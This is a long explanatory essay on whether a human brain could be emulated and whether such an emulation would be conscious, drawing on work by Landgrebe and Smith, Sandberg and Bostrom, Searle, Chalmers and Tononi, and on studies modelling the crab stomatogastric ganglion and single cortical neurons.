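The average over many gamblers grows by 5% a round, while a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, but three gamblers in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,150 because a few very lucky people hold almost all the money, while a gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

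Landgrebe and Smith apply the idea to machine learning. Training makes a model's average error small on a set of examples, but statistical theory guarantees a small error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of human behaviour could be adequate, because people keep encountering situations that no earlier record contains. Their opponents sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with enough units in a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right weights, and that it covers only a fixed function over a fixed range of inputs.

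But the gamble is a poor example of a process that nobody can model, since two numbers and a coin toss describe it completely. Someone who watched a single gambler could work out the rule by dividing each round's wealth by the previous round's, which gives only 1.5 and 0.6, about equally often. Wealth is non-ergodic but the growth factor isn't, so what observers can learn depends on which quantity they measure. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. The obstacle in those systems must then be something other than non-ergodicity alone.

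Landgrebe and Smith's warning about samples also applies mainly to models that learn from records of behaviour, as language models do. An emulation would compute behaviour from the brain's parts and how they interact, so it wouldn't need a record of every situation it might meet. Landgrebe and Smith believe that the brain is wholly material and responds adequately to situations it hasn't been prepared for. If so, an accurate copy of its mechanism should respond adequately too.

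### What an emulation would have to get right

Landgrebe and Smith make three replies to the physical argument for simulation. First, they point out that the physical Church-Turing thesis is a conjecture and that modern physics offers only incomplete models, which mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. Second, they argue that the thesis helps only after someone has supplied the equations and the starting state. A full quantum description of a brain would require specifying the forces among roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the initial state of them all, together with the environment. Third, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of a non-ergodic system, and so would not predict how that brain would behave in an open environment.

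As with chaos, a simulation only has to follow a course that the brain might have taken, so it doesn't need to produce the forecast that the last reply requires. Sandberg and Bostrom apply this standard to emulations in their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. The philosopher David Chalmers takes a similar position in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*.

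How much of the starting state researchers need depends on their goal. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of typical human behaviour and learning from one that resembles a particular person's brain more than any other brain. Only the second needs a particular person's memories, and even it probably doesn't need the exact voltage of every cell at one moment. Patients wake from general anaesthesia with their memories and habits, even though the drugs have greatly altered their brain activity.

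The figure of 10²⁶ particles is an obstacle only if a model has to include every particle. Three litres of water contain about 10²⁶ molecules, and a cook can predict when the water will boil without knowing where any of them is. Physicists call this scale separation, meaning that small, fast processes affect large, slow ones only through averages. It allows a model of a laser's light as a whole to leave out the individual atoms, but turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting their large-scale behaviour requires simulating the small scale too.

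Nobody has shown which case the brain resembles. Sandberg and Bostrom note that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small events sometimes have large effects. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, participants tended to favour models between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside parts of cells. Two participants expected that a coarser model might be enough, and two thought an early emulation might need the states or positions of protein complexes. The poll is weak evidence, but none of these answers requires modelling every particle.

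Landgrebe and Smith cite intoxication as evidence that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to work, since disturbing part of it does so much harm. This is a good reason to include chemistry in the model. But how drunk a person gets depends on the concentration of alcohol, not on the position of each molecule, so the example supports describing the chemistry by concentrations.

Landgrebe and Smith also extend their conclusion to "all organisms and also all of inanimate nature". That would include the atmosphere, which forecasters have useful models of. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that these models are partial and serve limited purposes. The dispute is then whether a partial model of a brain could be good enough to act as a person would, and calling the brain a complex system doesn't settle that.

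It's also unclear whether the limit they describe is one of principle or of practice. They call general machine intelligence "mathematically impossible", but in their discussion they write of the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models and accept that this is compatible with simulation in principle. They offer no theorem or physical law that would prevent anyone from obtaining an adequate model. A physical law would prevent it if behaviour depended on the brain's exact quantum state, because nobody can completely read out an unknown quantum state from a single copy. Sandberg and Bostrom say limits on scanning may be the main obstacle at that level. The known barriers to measuring synapses, channels and concentrations are practical, though they could last a very long time.

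### Hypotheses, parameters and levels

Even a model that does not simulate individual particles has an enormous number of unknown quantities. In *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, Stiefel and Brooks (2019) give four reasons why simulations of mammalian brains had not come close to explaining even the complexity of animal behaviour. The projects typically lacked a clear hypothesis. They had too few measurements to fix their parameters, and they had to combine several levels of organisation. Animal brains are also specialised for the environments in which the animals live.

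The lack of a hypothesis is a serious fault in an experiment, because nobody knows what result would count as failure, but it matters less if the aim is to copy a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation mostly requires knowing how the parts work, rather than understanding why the whole is organised as it is. They admit that it requires some of that understanding, since researchers have to know which data to collect and how to test the result. The specialisation of animal brains also gives modellers more work, because they have to supply a suitable body and surroundings, but it doesn't rule out a model.

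Stiefel and Brooks regard the brain's levels of organisation as an obstacle in principle. The levels are related as wholes and parts, so a cell is a whole relative to its molecules and a part relative to its tissue. Each level needs its own techniques and its own way of looking at the system, and results from one level don't translate easily to another. They also distinguish abstraction, which removes detail, from idealisation, which distorts the facts. A modeller who intends only to remove detail may misrepresent what remains.

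This describes a real difficulty for people who study brains, but it isn't clearly a limit on simulating them. A model with the right cells and the right interactions between them should produce the tissue's behaviour without a separate theory of tissue. For example, a correct simulation of neurons would produce the brain rhythms that arise from their properties, even if the programmer had never heard of those rhythms. The difficulty would be an obstacle in principle if wholes had effects that their parts and interactions don't determine, but the need for different microscopes doesn't show that they do. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) even consider large simulations probably indispensable for connecting the levels.

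### The crab's stomach rhythm

A stronger objection is that a model's parameters are poorly constrained. Biologists have studied this problem closely in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its outputs is the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts of spikes in a repeating sequence. Stiefel and Brooks describe the ganglion as very thoroughly understood, but not completely, mainly because its parameters vary and change.

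In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit. Each version had a different combination of synapse strengths and neuron properties. They found that widely different combinations could produce virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

A much simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a cell's membrane has two kinds of channel. One pulls the voltage towards +40 mV and the other towards −80 mV, and the strength of each pull is its conductance, which measures how easily current flows through the channels. The resting voltage is the average of the two targets, weighted by conductance. Conductances of 1 and 5 nanosiemens (nS) give

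V = (1 × 40 + 5 × (−80)) / (1 + 5) = −60 mV

Conductances of 2 and 10 nS also give −60 mV, so recording the resting voltage cannot distinguish the two cells. Injecting a current can, because it raises the voltage by the current divided by the total conductance. A current of 60 picoamperes raises it by 10 mV in the cell with the smaller conductances and by 5 mV in the other.

Real crabs show the same pattern. In identified neurons, conductances and the activity of channel genes each varied two- to sixfold between animals, according to the review *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis*, exposed the ganglion to fluid ranging from pH 5.5 to pH 10.4. The rhythms generally stayed robust between pH 6.1 and pH 8.8, but their sensitivity varied greatly between animals.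 Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, concludes that each animal has its own "good enough" set of parameters, and that the differences show when extreme conditions make the rhythm crash.

A model built by matching recordings can fit the normal rhythm perfectly and still have the wrong parameters, so it may fail when conditions change. Combining data from several animals can make the problem worse. If a rhythm needed the product of two conductances to be 4, an animal with values of 1 and 4 and another with 4 and 1 would both have the rhythm, but a model with the average values, 2.5 and 2.5, would have a product of 6.25 and would not. Trying every combination of parameter values isn't practical for larger circuits, because adding ten parameters with six possible values each would multiply the number of combinations by about 60 million.

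The same results also make a model easier to obtain in one respect. If real crabs produce a working rhythm with many different sets of values, a modeller who wants to simulate a typical crab doesn't have to find one exact set. But not every combination works, and some parameters need more care than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* describes 100 models with different parameters and similar outputs, in which the rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own conductances. A wiring map doesn't record those conductances, so for this circuit it would leave out the more critical parameters.

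A copy of one particular crab is harder to make, because it has to respond to warmth or acid as that crab would. Even here, the problem comes from relying on one kind of recording. Measuring the conductances directly, or recording under several conditions, rules out candidates that recordings of the normal rhythm can't. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) counts the crab ganglion among the small systems in which researchers have successfully worked upwards from the parts. Stiefel and Brooks use the same ganglion as a warning. Both descriptions are fair, since decades of work on it have produced general principles but no complete set of parameter values for one animal.

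### Software, hardware and noise

Even perfect measurements of one level of a brain would not be enough if that level couldn't be simulated without the level below. Computers are designed to avoid this problem. As The New Atlantis explains in a blog post about claims to have simulated a cat's brain, each layer of a computer needs a layer beneath it, but that layer can be replaced with a different one. The same program can run on different processors, and an engineer can simulate it without simulating their transistors. The New Atlantis argues that nobody knows which details of a brain a simulation can leave out.

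Euan McLean argues in *Is the mind a program?* that brains probably have no division between software and hardware. He asks for a causally closed level of description, one whose present state is enough to predict its future state without lower-level details. Engineers separate the layers of a computer so that it can run programs written for other machines, which a brain never has to do. Separation also takes extra energy, and evolution adapts existing mechanisms instead of building self-contained new ones.

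McLean's main biological example is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP also carries signals between astrocytes, brain cells that can influence neurons. Outside cells it breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less active and contributes to sleepiness. Inside neurons it is a source of cyclic AMP, which can change a neuron's response to other signals in less than a second and can affect how much neurotransmitter the neuron releases. A model that includes only spikes leaves all this out. Adding ATP means also adding whatever affects it, such as temperature and ion channels, and McLean expects the additions to continue until the simulation is too large to run.

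In *Everything and More*, Eric Mandelbaum grants for the sake of argument that the Church-Turing thesis covers all neural events. If only the wiring matters, he writes, mapping it is very hard but seems feasible. If neurochemical details matter as well, the route to an emulation is, in his view, much less clear. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta raises the possibility that cognition depends heavily on the properties of living cells. She is concerned there with what hardware could match the brain's robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency. A simulation could reproduce the brain's behaviour without matching these properties.

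A computer can simulate a system that has no separate software. *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* gives the example of a mechanical adding machine, which carries out a procedure that anyone can write down, even though it makes no sense to ask which part of the machine is the software. A simulation needs a level of description that is closed enough, meaning that the system's later states at that level can be predicted well enough from its earlier ones. McLean accepts that perfect closure is impossible and that closure comes in degrees. In *Is the mind a program*, he argues only against the claim that a practical simulation would have the same conscious experience as the brain, and leaves aside whether a program could approximate the mind.

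Sandberg and Bostrom reasonably suggest that a model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. If the same cells, in a state that the model describes as the same, respond slightly differently each time, the model can omit any detail whose effects are too small to distinguish from that variation. But the standard must also account for constant errors, which don't cancel over many spikes as random ones tend to. If a synapse's effect varies at random by 10% from spike to spike, its average over 10,000 spikes will be off by only about 0.1%. A model that makes the synapse 1% too strong has an error well within the noise on any single spike, but ten times the noise in the average.

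By this standard, a list of molecules that affect neurons doesn't show that a model must track each of them. The slow build-up of adenosine might need only one extra variable for each small region of tissue. Evolution also gives a reason to expect some closure, even though brains never exchange programs. Wild crabs have to keep digesting as the temperature, acidity and oxygen of the water change, and a circuit that depended on the exact arrangement of its molecules would fail. Their rhythms do survive moderate changes, though the crashes show that this tolerance has limits. eLife's *Why a brain is more than the sum of its parts* describes a model that treats a worm's nervous system as a whole, without separate neurons, and predicts the future behaviour of real worms. Although this is not an emulation, it shows that a very coarse description can sometimes carry enough information to predict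 behaviour.

An experiment on the crab ganglion could test both objections. Researchers would measure the cells and synapses of one animal, build a model from those measurements alone, and predict how that animal's rhythm would change and eventually break down in acid or heat. They would then compare the model's errors with the variation between repeated trials on the same animal, and check whether the model fits that animal better than it fits other crabs. If the model passed, the parameters would be obtainable for at least one circuit, and detail below the chosen level could be left out for that circuit. If it failed, they would add the next level of detail and try again. If models of such a small circuit failed at every measurable level, that would be much stronger evidence for McLean's view than a longer list of molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom list an emulation of one individual's ganglion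 among the milestones on the way to a whole brain, and they accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if no level were adequate.

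## Whether a simulated brain would be conscious

Some people accept that a computer could simulate a brain but doubt that the simulation would be conscious, meaning that it would have experiences such as a headache or the sight of something red. They argue that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and that a simulated brain might likewise talk and act like a person without feeling anything. If they are right, simulations can't be conscious even in principle, and neither a faster computer nor a better brain scan would change that.

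### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle, who believes that a computer can simulate the brain, gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. Rules in English tell him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which symbols to pass back out. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another is questions about it, and the symbols he passes out are answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

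A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing within him does. Searle's opponents deny that, and can say that the man's head now contains a second system whose understanding he doesn't share. Searle finds that idea absurd but doesn't prove it false.

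In another reply, which is closer to brain emulation, the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but lack the brain's "causal powers", meaning whatever enables brain tissue to produce a mind. He compares this to how a simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar.

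Searle allows that things other than neurons might have these powers. Martians with a different chemistry might have minds, he says, and people could build a thinking machine by duplicating the relevant causes. But he denies that any computer, present or future, could think solely because it runs the right program.

The comparison with storms works only if consciousness is more like wetness than arithmetic. In a discussion of the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, one writer notes that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. If consciousness is a kind of computation, simulating it would produce real consciousness. Searle would not accept that even the calculator thinks, because a machine that prints "4" does not understand that "4" means four. Neither comparison settles whether consciousness is a kind of computation. Unlike a simulated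 storm, a simulated brain could affect the world outside the computer much as a real brain does, by sending signals to a loudspeaker or a robot's arm.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Searle's main opponents are computational functionalists, who hold that mental states arise from computational processes, whatever physical medium carries them out (*Does neural computation feel like something?*). In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends a version he calls the principle of organizational invariance. According to this principle, two systems have the same experiences if their organisation is the same in enough detail to determine how they would behave. He defines a system's organisation as the number of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on earlier states and on inputs.

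He argues for it by assuming the opposite and showing where that leads:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of your brain has the same organisation as the original but no experiences.
2. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that does the same job. The chip turns incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, calculates a response, and turns the result back into signals that the neighbouring cells can use. Your behaviour doesn't change.
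3. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now exchange digital signals directly. The replacements continue until no neurons remain, and the result is the silicon copy.
4. You had experiences at the start and have none at the end. Either they vanished at a single replacement or they faded along the way.
5. If they vanished at once, swapping one neuron would switch a whole field of experience on or off. No known law of nature has a break of that kind.
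6. If they faded, then at some point you are watching a basketball game and describing the players' bright red shirts while you experience only a pale pink. You are rational and paying attention, but wrong about almost everything you are experiencing.
7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon copy probably has experiences after all.

People are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience. For example, some blind patients insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that such patients have impaired reasoning, whereas the person in step 6 reasons as well as ever.

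In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Searle suggests a different outcome. As chips replace your neurons, you realise that you are going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice saying that you see a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could hold the new belief that you are going blind, because the remaining neurons do just what they did before and the chips do just what the neurons they replaced did.

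A second version of the argument makes the change sudden. Suppose you see red where your silicon copy sees blue. If the surgeon replaces a tenth of the brain at a time, at least one of the ten steps must change the colour by enough to notice, because ten smaller changes couldn't turn red into blue. Now suppose the surgeon installs the silicon circuit for that step beside the original and adds a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look blue, then red again, but you would never notice, because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading. He adds that if the material mattered in this way, your experiences might be changing unnoticed right now, since the molecules in your brain are constantly changing.

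Searle and Chalmers agree that your behaviour could stay the same while chips gradually replaced your neurons. Searle argues from the premise that organisation alone is never enough for a mind, which Chalmers rejects. They also disagree about Chalmers's premise that any change in what you believe about your experience must show up in how your brain functions, which Searle denies.

The argument makes Searle's position harder to accept but doesn't refute it, and Chalmers presents it as a plausibility argument, not a proof. A sceptic who distrusts what the silicon copy says about its experiences has a similar reason to distrust a person whose brain is half silicon, because the chips guarantee that both would say the same things whatever they felt. Carrying out the experiment wouldn't settle the matter either. Chalmers expects the subject to report no change and thinks this evidence would be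 hard to dispute, but the subject would give the same report even if the experience had changed.

The principle also doesn't imply that every computer simulation would be conscious. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar materials to have the necessary organisation. The argument also begins with one chip for each neuron, whereas an ordinary computer uses a few processors to update all the simulated neurons in turn. Chalmers covers this case by imagining that tiny people replace the neurons and gradually take over one another's jobs, until one person does everything and keeps written records. He thinks the experiences would survive as long as the causal organisation did, even if that organisation existed only among marks on paper. Other theories differ from his view on whether the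 causal organisation would survive.

### Biological accounts

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, challenges the functionalist assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. According to Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, one of Seth's reasons is that some neurons interact directly with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. That would make the simulation larger, but it is an objection to conscious simulations only if the metabolism has to be real, as it would if feeling is part of how a living body keeps itself alive.

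Seth allows that things other than animals could be conscious. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes his position as "substrate flexibility", which lies between the view that consciousness can arise in any material and the view that it requires biology. Seth concludes that real artificial consciousness is unlikely if AI continues to develop as it is now, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. So he doubts that a simulation on present computers would be conscious, even if it behaved like a person, but accepts that other kinds of machine could be.

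Evidence that human consciousness depends on metabolism would not show that all consciousness does. Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, argues that most proposed links between biology and consciousness leave open the possibility of conscious AI. A stronger thesis would rule it out, namely that the laws of nature allow only things with biological states to be conscious. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes a similar point about bodily regulation. A simulated process differs physically from the biological one but may perform a similar function, so the physical difference alone doesn't show that consciousness requires biology.

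Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru try to say more exactly what a machine would need to be conscious. *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Milinkovic, 2026) summarises their theory, biological computationalism. They think that brains compute, but differently from ordinary computers in three ways. Brains combine separate events, such as spikes, with continuously changing voltages and chemical gradients. They have no clear boundary between software and hardware, as McLean also argues. Their limited energy shapes what they can represent and how they learn.

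A simulation can include the voltages, the chemical gradients and the energy supply as variables. The brain's lack of a boundary between software and hardware is a harder problem, and it challenges step 2 of Chalmers's argument. If a neuron affects its surroundings through electric fields and chemistry as well as synapses, a chip that reproduces only its spikes doesn't do the same job. Chalmers can reply that the chip has to reproduce those effects too, and he says the surgeon would also replace glial cells if they turned out to matter.

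Milinkovic holds that brains compute in physical time, through real ion flows and fields, while a digital machine runs a procedure that imitates the result. If consciousness depends on the brain's kind of computation, then even an accurate simulation on a conventional computer could lack it. He explicitly rejects the view that only biological systems can be conscious, and thinks that a new kind of physical machine might be conscious too. Burgess, who reported on the paper for The Debrief, notes that it is purely theoretical.

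### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives another reason the hardware could matter. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts together affect one another in ways they wouldn't if separated. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much of this causal structure the system would lose if it were divided where that does the least damage. If signals only pass forward through a system, Φ is zero.

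Suppose two cells, A and B, each copy what the other did a moment earlier. If only A fires now, only B fires next, and then A again. Cutting either connection destroys the pattern, so the pair does something that neither cell does alone. A computer can simulate the pair by storing two numbers and swapping them at each step. The numbers follow the same pattern as the cells, but the two places in memory don't act on each other directly. Instead, a processor reads both numbers and writes them back in swapped positions, using circuits that could also simulate a storm.

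According to integrated information theory, whether a computer is conscious depends on the causal structure of its physical circuits, not on the structure that its program describes. Tononi and Christof Koch concluded in 2015 that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it ran a faithful simulation of a human brain. They don't deny that such a simulation is possible or that it could behave as a person does. The theory doesn't rule out conscious machines either, since a machine whose physical parts acted on one another as neurons do could have a high Φ.

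Under integrated information theory, consciousness could therefore survive some forms of Chalmers's replacement, in which each neuron is replaced by a chip with the same physical connections. It would not survive the later stage, where one worker takes over every job, because those connections are then gone. This makes the theory hard to test on machines, since two machines could give the same answers to every question and still differ greatly in Φ. Talking to them could not show whether Φ tracks experience.

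Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, argue that much of the dispute about conscious AI is over which level of description matters. They distinguish five levels, from outward behaviour through computation and causal structure to the organism and its relation to its environment. They calculated the probability that current language models are conscious under different assumptions about which level is critical and how to read the evidence, and got results from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They warn that this range shows how much the result depends on the assumptions and is not an empirical estimate. A simulated brain would raise the same problem more sharply, because it would match a person in behaviour and computation while its hardware had little in common with a brain.

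### What philosophers think

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports the views of the 1,785 philosophers who took part in 2020, about 23% of those invited. Several questions relate to machine minds, though only some participants answered each one. The percentages include people who only lean towards an answer.

| Question | For | Against | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would someone survive if a digital emulation replaced their brain? | 27.5% | 54.2% | 1,016 |
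| Are some future AI systems conscious? | 39.2% | 26.8% | 1,092 |
| Are some current AI systems conscious? | 3.4% | 82.4% | 1,092 |
| Does the Chinese room understand? | 17.9% | 67.1% | 1,031 |

The question about uploading concerns personal identity as well as consciousness. A philosopher could think the emulation would be fully conscious but a different person, and so answer "death". Many apply similar reasoning to a teleporter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter. In the PhilPapers survey, 40.1% of 1,575 respondents thought the traveller would die, although the rebuilt person would not be digital.

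Respondents are much more open to consciousness in future AI than the answers on the Chinese room might suggest, but the two sets of answers are compatible. Searle himself thought that people could build a conscious machine, provided it had more than the right program. The question about future AI covers every kind of system, so we can't tell from it what respondents think about brain simulations in particular. The answers about current AI concern the systems of 2020.

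A poll like this can show that both sides have substantial support among professional philosophers, but not which side is right, since philosophers have no special test for consciousness in machines. Those who chose to answer may also differ from those who didn't. None of these questions covers whether a simulated brain would behave like the original.

### Why a limit on consciousness need not limit behaviour

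The two limits would coincide if consciousness acted on the brain from outside its physical processes. Suppose a feeling of pain could make a neuron fire when its chemistry and inputs alone would not. A simulation of the chemistry and inputs would miss that spike, and its behaviour would eventually differ from the brain's. This view implies that neurons do things their physical surroundings don't explain, which researchers could look for in living cells.

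Searle doesn't hold this view. He thinks the brain's physical and chemical processes produce the mind, so an accurate simulation of those processes would already include every spike that a pain helps to cause. The simulated person would wince and ask for an aspirin, and the simulated voltages would follow a course that real ones could have taken, but it would still be disputed whether the simulated person felt any pain. The claim that a simulation can't be conscious is therefore different from the claim that it can't reproduce a brain's behaviour and internal dynamics.

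## Experiments on how much a single neuron and synapse do

Chalmers assumes in his replacement argument that a chip could do a neuron's job. Neuroscientists have studied how complex that job is by building models of single cells and checking them against recordings. Their results also matter for comparing a model's parameters with a brain's neurons, because a parameter could stand for a neuron only if a neuron did very little.

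### From point neurons to branching cells

The simplest models in common use are point neurons, which have one voltage and no dendrites. In the integrate-and-fire version, each incoming spike changes the voltage by a fixed amount, and the change then fades. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets. Between spikes,

V = w₁e^(−t₁/τ) + w₂e^(−t₂/τ) + …

Here V is the voltage above rest, each w is the effect of one incoming spike, each t is the time since that spike arrived, and τ sets how quickly the effects fade. Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), uses 2 mV for w and 20 ms for τ. Three spikes that arrive together then raise the voltage by 6 mV. If they arrive 20 ms apart, the voltage just after the last one is 2 + 0.74 + 0.27, or about 3 mV. A cell with a threshold 5 mV above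 rest would fire in the first case but not the second. So even a point neuron is sensitive to timing, which a standard unit cannot represent.

Modellers have used point neurons to predict when a real neuron fires while an experimenter injects current into its cell body. But these models can't show how an input's effect depends on where on the cell it arrives, and the modeller adds the spike by hand.

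Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the spike itself in 1952, from recordings of the squid's giant axon. Their equation tracks the currents that flow through the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the injected current. The other terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage towards which that current pulls the membrane. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own voltage-dependent equation. The powers make the response steep. For example, raising n from 0.5 to 0.9 raises n⁴ from 0.06 to 0.66. As the voltage rises, sodium channels open and raise it further. Then they shut, potassium channels open, and the voltage falls. The equations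 reproduce the shape of a spike and the short period afterwards when the cell is hard to excite.

Compartmental models extend this method to the whole cell. They divide the dendrites into short pieces, each with its own voltage and channels, and let current flow between neighbouring pieces. Etay Hay and colleagues published a widely used model of a rat cell in 2011. It has 108 compartments in its upper (apical) dendrites and 83 in its lower (basal) ones, according to *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*. Such models can reproduce events that a point neuron leaves out, such as spikes that travel backwards into the dendrites and long calcium spikes that start near the top of the cell.

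Finding the right conductances is harder than writing the equations. *NOBLE* (2025) describes how modellers do it for human neurons. They trace the cell's shape, place ion channels along it, and run an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps varying the best candidates until their output resembles the recordings. They fit the small responses below the spiking threshold first, then the spikes. For one randomly chosen neuron, they kept 60 versions with different conductances. As in the crab's stomach circuit, many different settings fit the same recordings.

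### Matching a cortical cell with an artificial network

In 2021 Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how large an artificial network has to be to reproduce the output of Hay's model. The model represents a pyramidal cell, the cortex's main type of excitatory neuron, from layer 5 in a rat. They sent the model random spikes at rates equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones firing four times a second. The training data covered more than 200 hours of simulated time, with the cell firing about once a second. The network had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire in each millisecond, using only the incoming spikes.

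Ordinary fully connected networks failed, but a temporal convolutional network succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each and a window of 153 ms. This type of network slides learned filters along the recent history of its inputs. When the group varied the network's size, only networks with five to eight layers met their standard of accuracy.

That standard was an "area under the curve" of 0.991, and the seven-layer network scored 0.9911. This means that if someone picked at random one millisecond with a spike and one without, the network would rate the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.11% of the time. Its voltage predictions were typically off by 0.71 mV.

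These are good results, but a score of 0.9911 doesn't mean that the network predicted 99% of the spikes correctly. The group set the network's threshold so that it wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of silent milliseconds. There are about 999 silent milliseconds for every spike, so this allows roughly two false spikes per real one. Some of these may be near misses, since a prediction that is 1 ms late counts as both a missed spike and a false one. The group therefore also compared the timing of the real and predicted spikes directly.

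After training on random spikes spread over the whole cell, the network also closely followed the model's response to spikes that clustered on a few branches, arrived in synchronised waves or came without any inhibition. It had learned enough of the cell's rule to go some way beyond its training distribution, although Landgrebe and Smith are right that a training sample doesn't guarantee accuracy outside it.

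Much of the need for depth came from NMDA receptors. Excitatory synapses in the cortex have AMPA receptors, whose current rises and fades within a few milliseconds, and NMDA receptors, whose current lasts for tens of milliseconds and grows when the surrounding membrane is already excited. NMDA receptors can make the combined effect of two neighbouring active synapses greater than the sum of their separate effects. When the group removed these receptors and raised the input rates to keep the cell firing once a second, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. An integrate-and-fire neuron needed only one hidden unit.

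The number of layers needed also depends on what the network has to predict. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 study in which Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel reproduced a pyramidal cell's average firing rate with two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. Predicting individual spikes to the millisecond is a stricter test, but even that may not require seven layers. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the 2021 networks came close to their best performance with four.

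### Why the parameter count varies so much

The seven-layer network had 9.2 million trainable parameters, but Beniaguev and his colleagues warned that their networks set only an upper bound on the cell's complexity. A smaller network that they hadn't found might do as well, so the count doesn't show that one neuron is worth millions of parameters.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found much smaller models. The convolutional network has no memory, so for each prediction it must reprocess 153 ms of history from 1,278 input channels, or about 195,000 numbers. Spieler's group gave their model memory units, each holding a value that fades at its own learned rate. A small network with one hidden layer updates these values as new spikes arrive. A later version first adds up the inputs along each branch. The models in this table all imitate the same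 simulated cell and meet the 2021 standard for predicting spikes.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters per input |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (Beniaguev) | 9.2 million | 7,200 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 208 |
| Leaky memory model (Spieler and colleagues) | 53,000 | 41 |
| The same with branches | 8,104 | 6 |
| A smaller version with branches | 5,329 | 4 |

The cell is the same in every row, so the fall in parameter count from 9.2 million to about 5,000 reflects better-designed models. Design can also raise the count. *Parallel functional architectures* trained a four-layer network on a cell with 2,200 synapses, and the network had 31 million parameters, mainly because it used time steps of 0.2 ms instead of 1 ms.

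The same caution applies to the popular claim that a neuron equals about 1,000 artificial ones, which Solinsky and Pakhomov repeat. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the institute where the 2021 group worked, puts the figure at 600 to 900. Seven layers of 128 channels make 896. But Spieler and colleagues needed only about 20 memory units for an accurate fit, so the number depends on what counts as a unit. Across these studies, one standard unit is not enough to match this cell. Even when the cell had no NMDA receptors, the network with one hidden unit failed to match it.

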